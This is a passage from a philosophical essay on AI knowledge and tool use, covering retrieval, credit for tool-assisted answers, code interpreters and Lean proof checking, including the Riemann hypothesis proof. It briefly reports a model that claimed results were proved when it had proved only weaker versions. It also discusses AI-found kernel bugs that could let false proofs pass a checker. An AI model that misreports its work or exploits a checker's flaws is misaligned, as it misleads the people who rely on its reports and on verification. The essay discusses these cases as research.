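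Let *p*<sub>H</sub> and *p*<sub>L</sub> be the rates at which the model follows the high- and low-authority prompts, and let an arrow mark the rate after an exchange. They measured the effect as

[(*p*<sub>L←H</sub> − *p*<sub>L</sub>) + (*p*<sub>H</sub> − *p*<sub>H←L</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>H</sub> − *p*<sub>L</sub>)

The result was 68% for Qwen, 56% for Llama and 30% for a third model, OLMo, while exchanges along random directions had almost no effect. Natural variation in this feature therefore causes part of the choice. The formula adds the effects of two exchanges, so the score would be 200% if each exchange completely reversed the model's behaviour. On average, a single exchange accounted for between 15 and 34% of the gap, which means that much of the gap has other causes.

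The mechanism was also rather specific to the task. A direction learned from questions about colours had an effect of only 9% on questions about what objects are made of, compared with 57% for a direction learned from the materials questions themselves. For facts about countries and US states, the researchers could read a prompt's authority almost perfectly from the network's internal state, but swapping values along the direction changed the model's choices by at most 4 percentage points. They altered only one layer at a time here, so a larger intervention might have had more effect. Even so, a network can encode how authoritative a claim is without that information much influencing its answer.

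Adding redundant sentences to the prompt reduced the effect of authority from 45 points to 12 for countries, and from 49 to 7 for states, which is more worrying for the view that models can judge their sources. In the colour task, changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" made a difference of about one point in Qwen. Shih and colleagues varied only what the prompt stated about a claim's authority, and the word "definitely" is no evidence that grass is purple. The model may have been right to follow that word if the task was to answer from the text, but it should have rejected both versions of the claim if the task was to answer truthfully.

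Engineers can add a check of their own. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMargin*, had a model answer each question twice, once from its weights and once with retrieved passages, and then used a rule to choose between the answers:

*M* = *M*<sub>prior</sub> + 0.5 *M*<sub>bind</sub>

*M*<sub>prior</sub> measures how plausible the model rates the retrieved answer, compared with its own, given only the question. *M*<sub>bind</sub> measures how much more the retrieved answer gains in plausibility than the model's own when the question is added to the passages, which keeps the system from choosing an answer just because the passages mention it often. The system uses the retrieved answer if *M* is above −1.5. On two sets of questions, an 8-billion-parameter model using this rule had an average score of 42.6 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 37.3 without retrieval and 36.3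 with retrieval every time.

The rule serves part of the purpose of Fricker's monitoring, but it checks only the message and not its author. If a museum has just changed its closing time from nine to six, the old hours in the model's weights count against the correct new answer, and the rule does not favor the museum's own page over an anonymous blog.

### Whether models discriminate well enough

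The models in these studies are less credulous than Quinn, since they give less weight to rumours and private individuals than to official sources. If default trust or Lackey's view is correct, that is enough for knowledge in a simple case, such as when a search returns the museum's own current page and nothing contradicts it. The source is reliable, and a model that would have given a rumour less weight has some reason to accept what the page says. The model still fails Fricker's standard, because its general preference for official sources is based on other people's writing and is not an assessment of this museum's page.

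Cases where documents conflict are harder. Suppose the search returns the museum's page, which gives a closing time of nine, and three guidebook sites that have copied an old time of six. A model that responds to repetition will tend to answer six. If the guidebooks had copied the right time instead, the same model would answer correctly, but the number of copies would explain its answer as much as the museum's authority would. Its belief would be true but too dependent on luck to count as knowledge on any of these theories. Schuster and colleagues' results suggest that this was a risk for models of 2024 and 2025, at least when they answered without reasoning.

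Other parts of a deployed system can reduce the risk by discarding old pages and grouping copies before the model reads them. Schuster and colleagues warn that removing duplicates from real documents is difficult and should consider who published each one. A system that filtered and grouped documents well would meet Lackey's standard in cases where the model alone would not, much as children can learn from what they hear because adults shield them from the worst of it.

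## Who earns the credit for a tool-assisted answer

If a filter discards three outdated guidebook pages and the model then gives the museum's correct closing time, the filter deserves some of the credit. According to *virtue reliabilism*, this affects whether the model knows the answer, because knowing something means being right through one's own ability. John Greco, whom Wheeler quotes, holds that to say someone knows something is to credit her with getting it right. Clark points out that we would stop admiring a darts player's skill if we learned that her darts steered themselves to the bull's-eye, even if she scored as well as a champion.

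### Temp, Alvin and the two credit principles

Duncan Pritchard's example of Temp shows why reliability might not be enough for knowledge. Temp judges a room's temperature by reading a thermometer. The thermometer is broken, but a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room to match the reading, so Temp is always right. Pritchard concludes that Temp doesn't know the temperature, because his success is the helper's doing. In another example, Alvin has a brain lesion that happens to give him true beliefs about the answers to sums. The process is reliable and takes place entirely in his head, but it is a malfunction, and his correct answers don't reflect any skill.

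What both men lack, on Pritchard's view, is a process that belongs to their *cognitive character*, an agent's integrated set of stable, reliable ways of forming beliefs. He formulates the requirement in two strengths:

- The weak principle: if someone knows something, then her true belief comes from a reliable process, and this process is integrated into her cognitive character in such a way that her success is creditable to her cognitive agency *to a significant degree*.
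- The strong principle: someone knows something *if and only if* her true belief comes from a reliable process that is integrated in such a way that her success is *primarily* creditable to her cognitive agency.

The weak principle gives only a necessary condition for knowledge, so it can be combined with others, such as the absence of luck. The strong principle is a complete definition of knowledge. Kelp (2011) explains in *Extended Cognition and Robust Virtue Epistemology* that its defenders can't simply lower the threshold from "primarily" to "significantly", because in many cases of lucky true belief the person's ability still deserves significant credit. With the lower threshold, the strong principle might credit a model with knowing a museum's hours even when it had found the page of a different museum with the same name that happened to keep the same hours.

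### How the principles differ over tools

Clark changes Temp's story to show what each principle requires. In his version, the helper takes every Wednesday off. Temp notices that plans based on the thermometer tend to fail on Wednesdays and stops trusting it on those days. Clark thinks this is enough to satisfy the weak principle. On Pritchard's account, to satisfy the strong one, Temp would have to find out about the whole arrangement, so that he could take responsibility for relying on it.

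Pritchard prefers the weak principle, partly because people learn so much from others. Jenny, much like Lackey's traveller, gets off a train in a strange town and gets correct directions from the first person she asks. Her informant deserves much of the credit, but Pritchard thinks Jenny knows the way, provided she wouldn't have asked an obvious tourist or believed an obvious falsehood. Pritchard makes a similar argument about Otto's notebook. If Otto set it up himself, his later successes are primarily his own. If his wife set it up, taught him to use it and helps keep it in order, it is hard to say whether those successes are primarily his. Yet Otto seems to know what he reads there, and the weak principle can easily explain why.

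Krist Vaesen objects to the strong principle with the case of Sissi, an airport baggage inspector. Inspectors' vigilance drops by almost half within half an hour if they see only harmless bags, so the airport's new scanners sometimes add a fake image of a forbidden object. Sissi stays alert and spots a real bomb. With an old scanner, she would have had the same abilities but missed the bomb. Vaesen concludes that the new scanner best explains her success, and that she knows about the bomb without deserving primary credit.

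Kelp replies that the problem arises even without tools. In one case, Otto has no notebook, but a doctor gives him a drug that keeps his memory working. In another, Sissi stays alert because of a drug her supervisor developed. Everything that matters happens in their heads, but it is still unclear who deserves the credit. We credit Otto when discussing how well he uses his memory, but give the doctor more of the credit when discussing the drug. Primary credit seems to depend on the topic of conversation in a way that knowledge does not.

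He then offers two existing solutions. The first, from Greco, is that we use the word "know" to pick out good informants. For that purpose, it matters whether someone's faculties work and how she uses them, not how she came to have them. The second, from Ernest Sosa, is that a success must *manifest* an ability, which he defines as a disposition that would make success highly likely in suitably normal conditions. Sissi has such a disposition when she uses a new scanner, regardless of what anyone is discussing.

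Kelp's examples with drugs are convincing, but both solutions have problems. Kelp accepts that, on Greco's account, "Otto knows that he has an appointment" can be false in a conversation about his wife's help, though nothing about Otto has changed. Sosa's account depends on which conditions count as normal. If using Sissi's new scanner counts as normal, then perhaps using the self-steering darts does too, and the player's bull's-eyes manifest an ability after all.

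### Ownership and integration

Wheeler discusses Calvisius Sabinus, a rich Roman with a terrible memory whom Seneca mocked in a letter. Sabinus bought slaves, had them memorise poetry, and stationed them at the end of his couch during dinner parties to supply him with verses. He believed that he knew whatever his slaves knew. Wheeler argues that Sabinus was right to link credit to owning the ability that produced the success, but wrong about the kind of ownership. The kind that matters is *functional integration*, meaning that the resource works as part of the person's own cognitive system, rather than property. By this standard, a travel company that buys a database of opening hours can't conclude from the purchase alone that its assistant knows them.

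This gives Wheeler an answer to Vaesen. If the scanner's alerting technology is part of Sissi's mind, the extended Sissi has an ability she previously lacked, and her success is to her credit. Vaesen agrees. If the technology is only an aid, her case shows at most that people who use aids can know something without earning credit for it. Wheeler suspects such cases are unusual, because Vaesen stipulates both that Sissi would probably have failed without the technology and that her brain did not adapt to it.

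Wheeler also discusses Kenneth Aizawa's example of Otis, a student who skips his chemistry classes, smuggles note cards into the exam and gets an A. His tutor fails him because he didn't use the abilities the exam was meant to test. Wheeler answers that if Otis had used the cards long enough to integrate them into his thinking, he might have grounds to appeal.

On this approach, we have to decide where the knower ends before we can assign credit, so we can't use credit to decide whether the knower is the model or the deployed system. The deployed system includes its retriever, so it earns credit when the retriever works well, while the bare model does not. A review in NDPR (2018), a journal of philosophy book reviews, questions whether ownership adds anything, since philosophers already use integration to decide what belongs to a mind. The same review describes a rival proposal by Ben Kotzee,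 who gives people credit for having learned to use a tool correctly, regardless of how well they have integrated it. Kotzee's proposal is easier to apply to a model because we don't have to decide whether a search engine is part of the model's mind.

In *Knowledge and Cognitive Integration*, Palermos uses two of Greco's examples to explain what integration requires. In one, a brain lesion causes a man to believe, correctly, that he has a brain lesion, but the belief is so at odds with everything else he thinks that he couldn't reasonably accept it. In the other, a student picks the right method for a maths problem on a whim and could just as easily have picked a wrong one. Palermos concludes that an integrated process usually has to be normal for the agent and habitual, because an agent can learn where a habit fails and avoid relying on it there.

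Palermos thinks these features matter because they let the process and the rest of the agent's cognitive character affect each other. Someone whose abilities are connected in this way doesn't need positive reasons to trust each of them. It is enough that she has no doubts about the process, as long as she would notice if something went wrong. The NDPR review describes a similar idea in work by Mark Alfano and Joshua August Skorburg, who speak of extension only when feedback between the agent and the environment is reliable in both directions.

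Requiring continuous two-way interaction excludes many tools but not all. A model that reads one retrieved passage and answers is affected by the retriever but doesn't affect it. A model that searches, finds a page about the wrong city, adds the right city's name to its query and searches again is in a loop with the search engine, although it doesn't change the pages it finds. The loop is tighter between a model and its own notes, because the model can correct an entry that proves wrong. In *Active Externalism, Virtue Reliabilism and Scientific Knowledge*, Palermos also applies the approach to research teams, where many people and instruments share the credit.

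### Clark's problem with transparent tools

Pritchard gives Otto credit largely for deliberately setting up his notebook. Clark objects that he and Chalmers left this step out on purpose. People use their memories without monitoring them, and a tool that works like memory should be *transparent* in the same way, so that Otto thinks about the museum and not the notebook. Clark's dilemma is that Otto seems to earn no credit for using a notebook he doesn't inspect, but inspecting it makes it look like outside equipment.

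Pritchard doesn't demand such vigilance in every case. A child can know what she sees without knowing why eyesight is reliable, and he would treat a device fitted at birth the same way. For a device acquired later, he first says the user must form a view about its reliability, but then suggests it may be enough that she would respond if its output conflicted with her other beliefs. Clark doubts that new devices always need a period of scrutiny. He cites Frederick Adams's example of cataract patients, who can trust their replacement lenses immediately without knowing what makes them reliable.

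Palermos asks only that the agent be able to notice when a process is unreliable. Clark takes this to mean noticing consciously, and argues that even this requirement is too strong. He imagines Temp2, who sees the word "Wednesday" on her computer on the helper's days off. Her brain learns to give the thermometer less weight on those days, and she ignores it without thinking about why. If the helper changed his day off, her brain would slowly adjust. Clark argues that such automatic estimates of reliability apply to eyesight, memory and notebooks alike, so Otto can earn credit without inspecting anything. Clark acknowledges that this version of virtue reliabilism is the same as a sophisticated reliabilism in which the mind also estimates how reliable its sources are.

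Temp2 is more careful than Temp, but she still has his problem on the other six days. The thermometer is broken, and she is right only because the helper makes the room match its reading. Her case therefore illustrates how someone could meet the weak principle without knowing the temperature. Most of the thinking also happens in her brain, since the notebook makes no estimates. Clark accepts this and replies that the extended mind thesis never denied the brain's importance.

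Smart, Andrada and Clowes (2022), in *Phenomenal transparency and the extended mind*, dispute the claim that a resource must be transparent to be part of the mind. If they are right, Otto's notebook can still be part of his mind when he checks it. Isaac Record and Boaz Miller, whose work the NDPR review also covers, find that drivers who follow directions from a phone often have a duty to check them, and propose dropping automatic trust as a condition of extension. This makes credit easier to explain but loses much of the resemblance to memory that Clark and Chalmers's argument relied on.

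A search result is never transparent to a language model in quite the way memory is to a person, because it arrives as text in the context. The useful part of Clark's problem is his distinction between deliberate and automatic checking. A model might write out its reasons for doubting a page, or it might internally give an unreliable page less weight, with no sign of this in the text it writes. Either kind of checking could earn the model credit if it made the answer depend on how reliable the source was.

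### Three ways of finding the museum's hours

The first case is a model that receives the right passage from software that searched without being asked. The model's part is to understand the passage, apply it to the question and reject it if it is clearly wrong. This puts the model in Jenny's position, except that she chose whom to ask. It can satisfy the weak principle if it would have noticed a passage about another city or one that gave last winter's hours. If it would have repeated any passage it received, it deserves no more credit for its success than Temp does for his. The agency problem, that the model didn't start the search, reduces its share of the credit but doesn't remove it.

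Another model notices that tonight is a public holiday and decides it can't rely on its weights. It searches for the museum's holiday hours, includes the city in the query, opens the official page and checks the date. A worse choice at any step could have led to a wrong answer, so the model's choices largely explain why it is right. This comfortably meets the weak principle, but it is less clear whether it meets the strong one, because the museum's staff set the hours and published them accurately. On Greco's account, this help wouldn't count against the model when we judge whether it is a good informant.

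Checking has limits, though. The NDPR review describes a puzzle raised by J. Adam Carter and Jesper Kallestrup, who propose that an agent must have a reliable, non-circular way of endorsing the tool. Otto can't use his notebook to confirm that his notebook is reliable, and his memory is too poor to do so. A model that searches because its weights are out of date has the same problem, since it can't use those weights to confirm the new hours. It can still compare independent pages or notice an absurd result, such as a closing time earlier than the opening time. Clark gives a similar example of someone who questions a calculator because its answer is far from her rough estimate.

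A third model searches whenever a question contains the word "open", copies the user's words into the query and repeats the top result. Its habit gives it an advantage over the student who chose a method on a whim, because it would search for any other question containing that word. But Palermos valued habits because agents can learn where their habits fail. This model's weights don't change between conversations, so it can't learn from its failures unless it keeps notes. Any learning happened in training, which may have strengthened the habit because it usually led to correct answers.

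Whether training earns the model credit depends on how we treat help in acquiring an ability. Kelp's examples suggest that such help doesn't disqualify anyone, since people owe their abilities to teachers and doctors. One could also treat the habit as innate and apply Pritchard's exemption for eyesight. Even then, the model would have to respond when a result conflicted with other information it had. If the top result were for a museum in another country and the model repeated those hours anyway, its correct answers on other days would owe more to the search engine than to its own ability.

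### Whether models call tools when they need them

Knowing when to use a tool is part of using it well. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this skill in four small open models, using 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. Models differ in which questions they can answer alone, so the researchers defined the need for a tool separately for each model. Each model answered every question ten times without tools, with some randomness in its choice of words, and was counted as needing a tool for any question it got wrong at least once.

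They then offered the models a calculator for the arithmetic and a search tool for the factual questions, and recorded whether they used them. The choice was wrong, in one direction or the other, in 26.5 to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8% of the factual questions. These totals combine unnecessary calls with missing ones. To see how much skill the models showed, it helps to separate the two, using the numbers of cases that Cheng and colleagues report:

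| Model | Calculator calls when needed | Calculator calls when not needed | Search calls when needed | Search calls when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 26% | 17% |

A model that called tools at random would call them equally often whether or not it needed them. In seven of the eight comparisons, the model called the tool more often when it needed it, so most of the models had some skill at deciding when to call one. The smallest model used the calculator more often on problems it could reliably solve alone, so it would be hard to credit its decision to use the calculator on a problem it needed help with. It might still deserve credit for entering the right expression and reading the result correctly, but the study measured only whether models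 called a tool.

The definition of need is strict. A problem counts as needing a tool if the model fails at least once in ten attempts, and a model that is right 95% of the time on a problem has about a 40% chance of doing so (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>). Unnecessary calls are also a milder fault than missing ones. A bookkeeper who checks an easy sum on a calculator wastes a few seconds but is hardly less knowledgeable. By that standard, Qwen3-8B did fairly well at arithmetic, where it used the calculator needlessly in 38% of all cases but failed to use it when needed in only 3.5%.

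To find the cause of the errors, Cheng and colleagues also trained two simple classifiers, known as *probes*, on a model's internal state. One predicted whether the model needed a tool, and the other predicted whether it would call one. The first probe worked reasonably well for arithmetic in most of the models. It worked less well for the factual questions, perhaps because it is hard to tell from a question's wording how difficult it is. In the last layers, just before the model began its answer, the directions associated with needing a tool and with calling one were almost unrelated. The same was true in a model with 70 billion weights.

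When Cheng and colleagues traced individual cases in two of the models, they found that most errors occurred where the probe had judged the need correctly but the model acted otherwise, which they call a *knowing-doing gap*. The name overstates a little what the models know. The probe was trained to match the actual need, so it was always likely to be right more often than the model's behaviour. The network also may not use the information the probe can read, as with the signals of authority that Shih and colleagues found, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on this point is only correlational.

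The result nevertheless bears on Clark's solution, in which Temp2 earns credit because her brain's estimate of the thermometer's reliability determines whether she relies on it. These models contain something like an estimate of their own reliability, but it has too little influence on whether they call a tool. Having them first state whether they needed a tool didn't solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues found that the answers matched the actual need only weakly, and that Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" for every factual question. The extra step also changed whether the models called a tool in 18 to 49% of the arithmetic problems.

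All four models have 8 billion weights or fewer and are much weaker than the models in leading products, so we can infer little about current assistants from their error rates. The study also used single questions, whereas an agent on a long task can discover halfway through that it needs to search. The study's method would also work for stronger models and give a better idea of how much credit they deserve than a count of correct answers.

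The researchers reduced the errors by using the probe's predictions to control tool calls. When the probe predicted that the model needed the tool, their software forced a call, and otherwise it blocked the call. On problems held out of the probe's training, Qwen3-8B's wrong choices fell from 42% to 9% in arithmetic and from 30% to 20% on the factual questions. Like Temp's helper, the software makes up for a fault that the model doesn't correct on its own, but it does so by reading the model's internal state. Credit for the better decisions therefore goes to the deployed system, which includes both the model and the software.

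## Knowledge from calculators, code interpreters and proof checkers

A calculator that displays 776,223 after someone enters 777 × 999 is an instrument, like the device that logs the museum's door. It isn't telling anyone anything, as the museum's receptionist does, and people trust its result because such devices are reliable. Ernest Sosa calls knowledge gained this way *instrumental knowledge*. Roughly, he requires that the instrument, as built and placed, would not easily give a false result on that kind of question. He explains knowledge from testimony in much the same way, by the reliability of the source. This seems to leave out a difference, since a caller can reasonably resent a receptionist who lied, but it makes no sense to resent a calculator.

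There are three accounts of how the person with the calculator knows the product. She may *infer* it from two premises, that the display shows 776,223 and that calculators are reliable. This explains why she should stop trusting a calculator she has dropped in water, but most people have never considered the second premise, let alone gathered evidence for it. She may instead *perceive* the result, but she sees only digits and needs something more to get from them to a fact about numbers. Or the calculation may be a part of her own thinking that takes place in the device, as Clark and Chalmers argued about rotating shapes with a button in Tetris. She would then need no premise about calculators, just as someone working on paper needs no premise about pencils.

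On all three accounts, she doesn't know the product if she typed 99 instead of 999 and got 76,923. The accounts differ on whether she needs evidence that calculators are reliable. The same question arises when a language model uses a tool. Philosophers have debated it at length in response to a computer proof from the 1970s.

### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof that reduced the theorem to checks on 1,834 graphs, which are networks of points and lines. The checks took a supercomputer more than a month. Duede and Davey note in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that nobody has since found a proof that people can check without a computer.

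Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this had changed mathematics. As Duede and Davey reconstruct his argument, anyone who believes the theorem because of the computer relies on a premise:

1. The program reported that all the checks succeeded.
2. Carefully written computer programs reliably give true results.
3. So the checks succeeded and, given the part of the proof that people did themselves, the theorem is true.

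The second premise is about the reliability of a piece of equipment, which nobody can establish by reasoning alone. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians know the theorem only *a posteriori* (partly from experience) and not *a priori* (by reasoning alone). The lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quote him as writing that this knowledge "must be qualified by the uncertainty of our instruments".

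Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed that the knowledge was empirical but saw nothing new in that, because they thought mathematics had always been empirical in some sense. Swart (1980) replied that it is reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori, however people arrive at them. This doesn't quite answer Tymoczko's point, which was about how people actually know the theorem, not what kind of truth it is.

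Burge, who defended default trust in testimony, gave the most influential reply in 1998. He started from memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof remembers that she has already proved a smaller result, and carries on. She relies on her memory, but "my memory is reliable" is not a step in her proof. If it were, mathematics papers would have to include claims about their authors' memories. Burge classes memory as a *rational resource*, which a person may trust by default when she reasons, unless she has grounds for doubt. He does not class a thermometer as a rational resource, because trusting it goes beyond reasoning.

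Burge put Appel and Haken's program in the same class as memory because it did what they would have done themselves, only faster, and they understood what it was doing at every stage. Its print-out therefore gave them an a priori warrant, though a fallible one. They had to test the machine first, but in Duede and Davey's version of the reply, the tests showed only that the machine could do their reasoning for them, and their results were not part of the argument for the theorem.

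Burge later gave up a related claim, that a person can have a purely a priori warrant for believing what someone else tells her. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he came to regard this as a large mistake, because a hearer has to perceive the words, which makes her warrant at least slightly empirical. The same reasoning seems to apply to a print-out, which someone has to read. But it applies equally to a proof in a journal, so it doesn't help Tymoczko show that computers are a special case. Burge can still keep the more useful half of his reply, that someone who understands what a program does may trust its result without first collecting evidence that computers are reliable.

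### Processes too long or too obscure to survey

Paul Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person if she doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether its result is right. A month of computer operations is opaque to anyone because it is too long to follow. Duede and Davey argue that length alone does little harm. They use Kathleen Creel's distinction between *algorithmic* transparency, which means people know the procedure, and *structural* transparency, which means they can see how the code carries it out. Appel and Haken's program had both, although nobody could inspect every step of the run. A trained neural network generally has neither, because even people with access to its weights can't read off the procedure they implement.

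Suppose a network trained to recognise four-colourable graphs made no mistakes in testing and then classified all 1,834 of Appel and Haken's graphs as four-colourable. Duede and Davey accept that this would be strong evidence, but they deny that it would give an a priori warrant, because nobody would know what reasoning, if any, the network had done. Burge had made the same point about a mathematical genius whose explanations no one can follow. Her record may give others good reason to believe her. Duede and Davey add that this still wouldn't give them *mathematical* knowledge. A reliabilist could answer that they would still have knowledge, since a perfect record is good evidence of a reliable process.

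A bare model that multiplies two large numbers from its weights is in the same position as the genius. If it writes a three-line program instead, the model is still opaque, but anyone who can program can read the program. Duede and Davey propose a similar solution for mathematics. They would attach a transparent proof checker to the opaque system, and they argue that the checker's verdict can then give people a priori knowledge even of a theorem whose proof no human could survey. A code interpreter offers less, because it executes a program faithfully but doesn't check that the program answers the question.

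### Working out tonight's closing time in code

Suppose the museum's timetable states that it closes at six, except on the last Friday of each month, when it closes at nine. A user asks about tonight, Friday 27 November 2026. The model has to turn the timetable into a rule, write the rule as code, have the interpreter run it, and read the output. If *d* is the day of the month and *n* the number of days in that month, the correct rule is that the museum closes at nine if

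today is a Friday and *d* + 7 > *n*

Here 27 + 7 = 34, which is more than 30, so the museum is open until nine. The process can go wrong in at least four places, even if the model really ran the code.

| Failure | Example | Answer for 27 November | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False input | The model uses last year's timetable, when the late evening was a Thursday | Six (wrong) | Checking the date on the timetable |
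| Wrong formalisation | The model translates "last Friday" as "fourth Friday" | Nine (right) | Trying a month with five Fridays |
| Faulty code | The model writes Friday as day 5, but Python's weekday function counts Monday as 0, so 5 is Saturday | Six (wrong) | Trying a date known to be a late Friday |
| Misread output | The program prints a week of closing times and the model copies Saturday's | Six (wrong) | Comparing the answer with the output |

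The wrong formalisation is the only one of these errors that gives the right answer, because November 2026 has four Fridays and the fourth is also the last. October had five, so the same program would have given a closing time of nine for the 23rd, when the museum closed at six, and six for the 30th, when it closed at nine. The program's rule works only in months with four Fridays, which is seven or eight months a year.

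The code matched the model's rule, the computer ran it correctly, and the model reported the output accurately. But the answer was right only because of the month in which the user happened to ask, so the model didn't know that the museum was open until nine. However reliable an interpreter is at running a program, it can't correct a mistake made in turning the question into that program. Running the code again or rewriting the same rule in another programming language would repeat the mistake. Someone who compared the code with the timetable could spot the error at once, which is an advantage of code over an answer from the weights.

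Wang (2026), in *KAPPA*, found models making a similar mistake with proofs. KAPPA is software that uses language model agents to translate the proofs in statistics papers into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The agents compare each translated statement with the paper before anyone tries to prove it. When the same model worked in Lean without this procedure, it reported some results as proved although it had proved only narrower versions of them. KAPPA also found the known errors in the uncorrected versions of three published papers, each at the step named in the public correction.

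### What a proof checker establishes

Lean relies on a small trusted component called the *kernel*. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that every proof has to pass the kernel before it counts. It doesn't matter how the proof was found. A language model can guess each step or copy it from elsewhere, and a correctly working kernel will still reject any step that doesn't follow. The model's opacity therefore matters much less in mathematics than in most other subjects people ask it about.

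The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* points out that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that it is the statement someone intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> has no solutions in positive whole numbers if *n* is 3 or more. A two-line version in Lean looks right but allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero, so it is false, because 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. People would discover that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. But if a mistake made the theorem weaker rather than false, Lean would still accept a correct proof of the weaker statement.

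In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to the Xena blog, in about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who assumed that Lean code meant the computer had checked the main result would have been wrong about one time in eight. Some statements are also very long. A Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the most important ones.

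People must also trust the kernel itself. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, including some in Lean's kernel that could have let a false proof through. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to, but Lean's developers didn't want to depend on that. Breitner and Claude built a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a proof that the logic it accepts is consistent. de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this proof assumes ordinary set theory is consistent, and that the compiler used to turn con-leche into a working program could still have bugs. A second version, con-ron, is written in another programming language, which makes a compiler bug unlikely to go unnoticed. The older kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, so trusting the new checker still depends partly on trusting the old one.

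These events complicate the debate between Tymoczko and Burge. Burge's view allows trust by default only until someone has a reason for doubt, and the bugs of 2026 were such a reason. The developers responded much as Tymoczko might have expected. They ran proofs through several independently written checkers, as a laboratory might repeat a measurement with different equipment, and added protection against memory errors. So even on Burge's view, confidence in a large Lean proof now rests partly on evidence about machines, although the proof itself contains no claims about them.

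### Who knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function ζ that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is not a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude.

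The next day, two groups who develop Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four grounds:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, which the communities had isolated in a separate file.
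- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

People therefore had to read only one short statement and the definitions behind it, not the 17 million lines. This puts the Riemann hypothesis in a much better position than the classification of finite simple groups. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also checked that the proof used no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version that proves exactly the same statements in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein tested it with six kernels, and all of them accepted it.

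Claude may have been the first to know that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, when he and Claude reached the generalised form of the hypothesis. But "Claude" can mean the model's weights or the deployed system, among other things. The weights did not contain the proof, so a new conversation without the project's files would have had no access to it. Mowshowitz also describes a conversation in which Claude put the chance of such an effort succeeding within 40 days at 0.05%. If any AI system knew in mid-November that the hypothesis was true, it was the deployed system, which had the files and could run them through Lean, rather than the weights alone.

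Alpöge's own claim is strong but unusual. He wrote that he had guided the work to the right setting, combining two ideas from a simpler problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". His choice of approach earns him a share of the credit. But he published no explanatory paper, and *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as betting that most of the proof would turn out to be unnecessary. He seems to have known that the theorem was true without fully grasping the argument, and he depended on Lean for the parts he hadn't followed. On Duede and Davey's view, this dependence doesn't prevent knowledge, even a priori knowledge, as long as the checker does openly and mechanically what a human referee would do.

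The people who compiled the code and ran the checkers on 21 November knew the theorem without taking Alpöge's or Claude's word for it. De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians value proofs because anyone can, in principle, go through one alone and so have reasons to believe the theorem that don't depend on testimony. Running a checker preserves part of this independence. People who run one still rely on whoever wrote it and on the experts who vetted Mathlib's statement, but they can repeat the test themselves and, if they know some number theory, read the statement too.

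Most other mathematicians learnt that the hypothesis was true through ordinary testimony, from either the announcement or the certification. Testimony is a legitimate source of mathematical knowledge, and number theorists routinely accept results in geometry from colleagues. The certification gave mathematicians better reason to believe the result than Alpöge's announcement the day before, because the communities had checked the work and explained how. If mathematicians as a group can know things, they more plausibly learnt this on 21 November than on the 20th, although hardly any of them had looked at the code.

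Nearly everyone lacked an explanation. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, observes that no human has read the original code through, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a proof ought to be intelligible and shareable among mathematicians. Duede thus holds both that a checker can give knowledge of a theorem whose proof nobody can survey and that such proofs lack something important. These claims are compatible if the missing element is understanding. But "empty triumph" is too harsh for a result that settled a 167-year-old question, and people can work towards the explanation afterwards. By 22 November, Rubinstein had already posted a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, stated in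 the classical terms that number theorists use, but doesn't yet prove any of them outright.

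## Knowledge held by a whole pipeline of components

A code interpreter or proof checker passes its result to a model or a person, who can then know it. But when the components of a deployed system each handle only a piece of a task, it isn't obvious that any of them knows the answer the user reads. The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins studied airline crews and naval navigators who divide their work in this way.

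### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

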